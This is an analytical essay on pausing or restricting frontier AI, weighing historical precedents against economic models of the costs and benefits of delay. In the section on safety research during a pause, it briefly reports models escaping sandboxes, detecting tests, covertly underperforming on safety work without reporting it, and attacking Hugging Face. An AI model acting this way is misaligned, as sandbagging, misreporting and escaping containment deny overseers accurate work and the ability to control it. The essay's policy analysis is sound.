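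Conditions were unusually favourable for a pause. The scientists involved mostly knew one another, depended on a few public funders, had almost nothing to sell yet, and expected to be back at work within a year or so. They could also study the danger in weakened bacteria, whereas weaker AI models are a less reliable guide to stronger ones.

Even this success was less complete than Dyson thought. The Asilomar agenda excluded biological weapons, although Soviet biologists attended. By then, Biopreparat was preparing to use the same techniques to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The pause restrained scientists who worked in the open but did nothing to expose secret research.

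### Human cloning and He Jiankui

Researchers in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries soon outlawed the cloning of people. The evidence of harm came from animals. Most cloned embryos failed, and some of the animals that survived birth were sick. As far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned child. Sandberg's explanation in *Differential Technology Development* is that hardly anyone wants one.

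Scientists set a looser limit on editing the genes of embryos, which changes a child's descendants as well as the child. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had a reliable way to keep a father from passing on the virus, so the girls bore the risk for very little benefit. He had told several American scientists about his plans, and none of them warned the public.

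A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work an explicit crime. No other scientist is known to have followed him. The limit did not stop him, but it may well have discouraged others. It will be harder to maintain if demand grows, and in 2025 American start-ups were already raising money to edit embryos to prevent inherited diseases.

His case also shows why the number of people able to break a limit matters. If n people could do it and each has an independent chance p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 2% for two people, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Real decisions, however, affect one another. Imprisoning one scientist deters others, while in a race one company's decision to go ahead pushes its rivals to do the same.

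### Mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. A mirror bacterium would have all its main molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They thought that building one would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try to build one, and funders not to support such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

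Their evidence was indirect. Experiments with single mirror molecules suggest that the body has trouble breaking them down, but nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence face the same difficulty and put the burden of proof in the same place. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The scientists have found it harder to agree where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would help people make long-lasting drugs but would also bring a mirror cell much closer.

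The restraint on mirror bacteria is the nearest precedent for stopping a technology before anyone can build it. Mirror bacteria were also fairly easy to give up, because no company was about to sell them and chemists can make small mirror molecules without them. Since nobody knows how to build them yet, two years without anyone doing so is weak evidence that people would hold back once they could.

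### Nuclear power: were the limits too strict?

Many people now think that the forces Brown and Duguid credited with slowing nuclear power led to a mistake. In December 2023 more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The main argument is that people burned more dangerous fuels instead. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, a coal plant built in its place would kill about 200 people a year, compared with fewer than one for the reactor.

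Regulation was only part of the reason for the slowdown, though. American utilities were cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. The low death rate comes from plants built under strict rules, so it can't prove that the rules were unnecessary. Chernobyl's reactor lacked the strong containment building that Western regulators required. It seems likely that some of the rules were worth having, but that regulators and protesters paid too little attention to the harm from coal. Anyone who wants to limit AI should likewise ask what people would use instead.

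### Where AI falls

The cases differ on five features that affect whether a limit lasts. The ratings describe each technology as it was when people were deciding whether to restrict it.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Who could build it | Visibility | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | Uncertain | Very high | One state, soon two | Large plants, but secret sites | None |
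| Biological weapons, 1969 | None | Disputed | Several states | Low | Nuclear weapons |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Unproven | Possible | Dozens of laboratories | Low, but most scientists publish | Safer experiments |
| Cloned or edited babies | Small so far | None | Many clinics | Low | Other fertility treatment, embryo screening |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Doubtful | Nobody yet | Low | Mirror molecules made by chemists |
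| Nuclear power | High | Indirect | A few industries | High | Coal and gas |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Very high | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for training, low for research and copies | Existing and narrower AI |

The main obstacle to restricting AI is its value. Most successful limits applied to things that few people wanted or that had a good substitute. AI companies are already selling their models and expect far more from the next ones. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons bring little military advantage once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being useful. A country might make do with existing AI for medicine and office work, but existing AI is not an adequate substitute if a rival has something much stronger.

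The number of builders is more encouraging, since far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than could splice genes in 1974. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that AI weapons, unlike atomic bombs, are likely to be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide. That is fair for a copied model, but training a frontier model is still expensive and difficult to hide.

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it and when a single authority can decide and enforce. AI training meets the first condition and fails the second. It partly meets the third, since two governments could together restrict most of the companies that matter, but neither can command the other. Maas reached a similar verdict in 2022, noting that states had often abandoned projects that were far from yielding benefits and had nothing to sell in the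 meantime. AI companies have had products to sell at nearly every stage.

### The cases nobody remembers and the ones nobody sees

Anyone who judges from famous examples will underestimate how common restraint is, because people forget the weapons that states abandoned. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust as a weapon, and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

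A long list of abandoned technologies can overstate how often restraint worked, because many of the projects might have failed anyway. Nuclear aircraft were expensive and needed heavy shielding to protect their crews. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars a century ago partly because buyers thought petrol more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. We can learn much about restricting AI only from cases where people wanted a technology, could have built it and still held back.

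Secret violations make limits look more successful than they are. A scholar comparing arms treaties in 1985 might well have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the best evidence against it was still hidden. Violations of limits on human cloning could also go unnoticed, since a cloned child would look like any other child. Forgotten cases bias the record the other way, but the two biases don't cancel out. Hidden violations matter most for technologies that are hard to see, which is a reason to trust the record less on AI research and stolen models than on data centres.

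### Can technology be stopped?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has carefully stated the idea of technological inevitability, in a version Sandberg discusses as the "technology completion conjecture". It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. For example, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

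The everyday claim that technology cannot be stopped is false over periods of decades. Most states that considered nuclear weapons don't have them. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. History can hardly refute the broader claim that any possible technology will eventually be built, because a technology that nobody has built may still arrive later. But that claim matters less to a government than it seems to, since a limit that held for 50 years would be a success by the standards of almost any law.

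Sandberg observes that none of the bans he examined prevented every violation, and he expects somebody to build cheap, deadly technologies sooner or later, whatever the law says. An imperfect ban is good enough when each violation does limited harm, as He Jiankui's did. If one violation could kill everyone, the ban is good enough only if it delays that violation long enough for people to prepare a defence.

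Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that such a belief among influential people "has real consequences". Smirnov's argument worked in roughly this way: the Americans were bound to be developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to develop them too.

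Past restraint does not prove that AI can be restrained, either. None of these precedents combines very high commercial value with very high military value, and Maas himself warns that they offer no reliable path for AI. The precedents give good reason to think that scientists can pause for a few months and that powerful states can keep a technology from spreading to most others, but much less reason to expect two rivals to give up something that both think decisive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, but also value it for widening the range of proposals that governments will consider.

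Restraint could be easier with AI than it was with the atomic bomb, because a shared fear of losing control could give Washington and Beijing a reason to stop. Truman and Stalin lacked that reason, since the bomb mainly threatened their enemies and they never had to fear that it would act on its own.

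## What delay would cost and what it would buy

Even if every government kept to a limit, people would go without whatever the technology could have given them. The best-known rule for weighing such losses against uncertain dangers came out of a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a statement of the precautionary principle. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces the statement. Under the principle, when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. The participants had toxic chemicals in mind, but supporters of a conditional prohibition on superintelligence also put the burden of proof on whoever wants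 to build it.

### Precaution against precaution

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Strict testing of medicines, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from them. Sunstein also discussed a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to over 100 lives a year. But compliance spending makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By one estimate, every $7 million spent on complying with regulations leads to one death, so the rule might kill nearly 30 people a year. Sunstein did not vouch for the estimate, but a regulator who must guard against every plausible harm would have to guard against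 those deaths too.

The Wingspread statement already partly addresses this by requiring people to examine all the alternatives, including no action, but it doesn't explain how to choose when every alternative is dangerous. Sunstein proposed narrower rules in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. If a harm could be catastrophic, they should take special care against the worst case, because people tend to underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters.

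Max More, who had called relinquishment ethically appalling, answered the precautionary principle in the mid-2000s with a "proactionary" one. It treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Regulators must count the benefits that would be lost to a restriction, and should consider one only if the harm is severe and reasonably probable. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could still support a limit under this principle. More's principle and the Wingspread statement lead to opposite conclusions mainly when nobody can prove either harm or safety, which is roughly the situation with superintelligence.

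### When waiting is worth paying for

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Suppose that a technology is worth 1 a year if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case launching it would do irreversible damage of 100. Suppose also that waiting a year gives people a 20% chance of discovering the danger if there is one. Waiting loses 0.9 on average, because there is a 90% chance that the technology is safe and they give up a year of its benefits. It gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 100, or 2, which is more than the loss, so they should wait. If they could repair the damage for 10, waiting would gain only 0.2 and they should launch. Waiting would gain nothing, whatever the size of the damage, if people learned nothing during the year and made the technology no safer.

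People can also learn about a technology by using it, and a pause prevents that. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who cannot tell what a company knows about a risky technology or how much it cares about harm to others. The paper proves that the best guaranteed result comes from a cap on how fast the company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. This supports pacing in general, but the theorem does not set the speed, and a regulator who thought the danger great enough could set it to zero, which would be a pause.

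Option value can also justify preparation that doesn't delay AI development. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want radical efforts to keep society's options open. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly asked for the means to slow down later.

### The break-even point

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. The delay would therefore save more present lives than it loses if it cut the risk by more than about 0.73 points, for instance from 10% to 9.2%.

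The exact figure is slightly lower, because someone who dies during the delay has lost nothing if the AI would have killed everyone anyway. If the risk after the delay is p, the break-even reduction is 0.73 × (1 − p) points, which is 0.66 when p is 10%. The simpler figure is close enough to show how much the other assumptions matter:

| Assumption | Break-even cut in extinction risk from a year's delay |
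|---|---|
| AI prevents every death | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| AI prevents every death, and each person saved lives 10 more years, against 40 for the average person alive | 0.18 points |
| AI prevents every death, and future people count equally, with 130 million births a year for 1,000 years | 0.04 points |

The deaths that count against a restriction are those that only the restricted AI could prevent. Kurzweil's argument about patients is strongest against a ban on whole fields of medicine, whereas a ban on superintelligence would let researchers keep using existing AI to look for cures. But a slow rollout does not reduce the harm from delay. If a cure takes ten years to reach everyone, starting a year later still makes each patient wait a year longer.

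Counting life-years favours delay if AI provides ordinary medicine, because most people who die are old and would gain less time than the average person stands to lose. If AI could make old people young again, their age would no longer matter, and the break-even point would return to about 0.73 points.

Counting future people makes the case for delay much stronger, since extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay hardly affects most of them. But something else could destroy humanity during the delay. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an earlier analysis that weighs these other dangers, finds that it is best to launch once another year of safety work would raise the odds of survival by no more than the other dangers would lower them. It still finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational.

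Nobody has measured how much a year of delay would reduce the risk. To justify that year, someone who puts the risk at 10% must expect it to remove about a fourteenth of the risk, which seems plausible if researchers use the time well. At 1%, it would have to remove nearly three quarters. If the risk is 10% and AI would prevent every death, a delay of more than roughly 13 years leads to more deaths among people alive today than it prevents, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. Justifying a ban lasting decades therefore requires a much higher estimate of the risk, a lower estimate of the benefits, or concern for people not yet born.

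### What is wealth worth?

Delaying AI could also mean forgoing economic growth. The economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Another year of AI is worth the risk if a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption, since 1% of ten times consumption equals the 10% gain. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption, so in this model the risk is worth taking.

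As people get richer, they value extra life more relative to extra money, so the ratio rises from six and eventually reaches ten. With logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of about one in three. If satisfaction levels off faster, in a way economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from ten to five, below the starting ratio of six, so they should not start at all.

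In Jones's second model, the risk of catastrophe comes only once, at the start, and AI can improve health. If the value of extra money levels off at the faster rate, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, they should accept 29%, because extra money eventually adds little to a life, while living twice as long is the same kind of gain as not dying in a catastrophe.

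Jones says his risk figures are made up, and he leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", an extension of his model, considers pausing. A correction in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice under some of the paper's assumptions.

### Slower adoption of a faster technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, considered less final disasters, such as AI-aided cyberattacks or mass unemployment. They asked how quickly industries should adopt a technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their example, there is a 20% chance of such a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology by then could not go back to the old technology.

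In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and after 20 such years the probability has fallen from 20% to about 8%. The best plan is therefore to start in the least dangerous industries and speed up later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay makes little difference to them.

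The result depends on the damage being large. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology, so waiting doesn't slow learning. They suggest that if early use taught people about the danger, it might be worth experimenting in a few industries first. Their model concerns the use of a technology that already exists, so it supports a cautious rollout more directly than a ban on building the next AI system.

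### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), by contrast, focuses on the people who will die without superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it immediately increases average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

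That startling figure compares launching now with never launching. The choice between launching now and launching later is very different, because people who wait may still get the 1,400 years. Let p₀ be the risk today and g the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes. With r = −ln(1 − g), Bostrom's simplest model gives the best delay in years as

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

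where m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these results:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
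| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If the research goes very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it goes very fast, the work is soon done and a long delay is unnecessary.

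One of Bostrom's assumptions makes delay look much more deadly than it is. He assumes that a constant 2.5% of people (1 in 40) die each year, which is about 205 million deaths, when the actual number is about 60 million. People do have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths come later. With the actual rate of 0.73%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to nearly 12 years. At a rate of 1%, which roughly allows for people getting older while they wait, it is still about 9 years. His preference for short delays is therefore much less well supported than his table suggests, at least when safety improves slowly.

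When Bostrom adds a preference for earlier benefits and a reluctance to gamble with one's life to his models, he still mostly finds modest delays best. He also points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose by an early launch and may not live to see a late one, whereas a healthy young person can wait. Any single date would make some people run a risk for the sake of others.

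Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now and sets aside the value of future generations. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström rejected the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's online discussion, another critic said the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" and expected people to quote it as if it justified speed. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse counting only people alive now as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

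The economic models reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about what AI provides and whether a mistake can be undone. In Jones's model, much more risk is worth taking if AI prolongs life, and Bostrom would have much less reason to hurry if AI only made people richer. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend patience because the disaster they model is partly irreversible and people can learn over time whether it is coming. Someone who accepts all the mathematics can still favour anything from an immediate launch to a delay of decades.

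### What could researchers do with the time?

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would harm safety research. Researchers learn by trying their methods on capable models, she wrote, and a pause would leave them with old ones. They had made far less progress before 2020, when they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. Amodei thought much the same in 2023 but has since changed his mind.

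During a pause, researchers could still study existing models, which now give them plenty to work on. Current models break out of sandboxes, suspect that they are being tested and sometimes do poor work without reporting it. Belrose's objection was stronger when models could do none of this. It still applies to a very long pause, because researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from the old models and could not be sure that their solutions would work on stronger ones.

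AI can also do some of the safety research. Anthropic's models have beaten human researchers on one open safety problem, so a year of delay may now allow more safety research than it would have in 2023. But GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed when OpenAI described its task as safety research, so people would have to spend some of the added time checking the models' work.

Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the system that worries them. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This plan would be sensible if developers could contain the finished system, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, and a stronger system might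 do its worst damage before anyone decided to deploy it.

Safety research needs computing power as well as time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At full speed, a company uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If the chance of catastrophe under that allocation is 25%, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early in the period, reduces it to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, but AI capabilities are not delayed.

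A reduction of 11 points without delay would far exceed the break-even point for a year's wait. But Gan's starting risk and the effectiveness of safety research are assumptions, and a company that cannot use more chips to improve safety would gain nothing by reassigning them. Gan also finds that the best source of the extra computing power depends on the company. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. For such a company, slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to fund more safety research. But slowing down would also leave people exposed for longer to whatever dangerous models already exist.

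Delay would also help people outside the laboratories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the costs of adapting to new technology may rise with its speed. Workers need time to find other jobs, and courts and regulators need time to adjust. Rapid change might also give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to take control of institutions. Delay could bring these benefits even if alignment remained unsolved, provided governments used the time. The American government has so far done little to secure hospitals and power grids against AI.

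### Overhang and the race after a pause

Belrose also warned of an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years but let research continue, and better methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds a year. After the pause, a developer could match a model that would have needed nine times as much computing before it. Without the pause, people would probably have seen several models in between and might have learned from their faults. New chips would make the jump larger.

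Even with the jump, the most dangerous models would not normally arrive earlier than they would have without a pause. They would probably arrive later, because companies would buy fewer chips and do less research while they couldn't use the results. The danger is that capabilities would rise suddenly. Governments could reduce that danger by also limiting research and chip purchases, which is much harder to enforce, or by lifting the limit in stages. For example, if each new model could use at most three times the effective computing of the last, and had to wait six months after it, developers would need two steps instead of one to use up a ninefold overhang, with six months between them for study.

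Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week postponement would gain only a few days suggests that most progress carries over. The more realistic worry about a short pause may be that it gains too little time, rather than that capabilities jump when it ends. Nobody has yet paused all frontier training for years, so how large an overhang that would create is still a matter of theory.

Less careful developers could also take the lead if they did not join a pause. Whether a pause would hold depends on enforcement, but Bostrom describes one form that needs none, in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety until a rival catches up. Anthropic did something like this when it held back Mythos for several months and still stayed near the front. A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom warns that if it exempted national security, work would move from civilian companies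 to the military. That might lead to more destructive uses and less public scrutiny.

### If the pause never ended

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing AI to a swimmer who intends to enter cold water but always thinks "not today". Even if people's preferences are consistent over time, those in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and their successors may feel the same. Competition would normally prevent this, but a worldwide ban with good inspections would remove the competition and so be harder to end.

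If AI would have prevented every death, a pause that never ended would mean that everyone alive today eventually dies. A 2% chance of a one-year pause becoming permanent would therefore mean 164 million expected deaths among people alive today, compared with 60 million from the year itself, and would raise the break-even point from 0.73 to about 2.7 percentage points. Future generations would still be born, which makes permanent stagnation far better than extinction by most people's standards. But Bostrom has long classed it as an existential catastrophe too, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could have.

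The biologists who paused gene splicing had planned a meeting to decide how to resume, and they did so within a year. Nuclear power, by contrast, grew slowly for decades after the public turned against it, even though few countries banned it outright. A pause on AI would be easier to end if governments specified beforehand what evidence would be enough to lift it, but the *Statement on Superintelligence* does not specify that evidence.

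Legislators could give the pause an expiry date, so that it ended unless they voted to renew it. That would make the pause less likely to become permanent, but development might restart before anyone had solved the safety problem. Whether to accept that risk should depend on how dangerous people expect superintelligence to be. Someone who thinks it would almost certainly kill everyone gives up very little if the pause never ends, because the good future it prevents was so unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would give up a 90% chance of surviving and gaining whatever superintelligence can provide, and so has good reason to insist on an expiry date.
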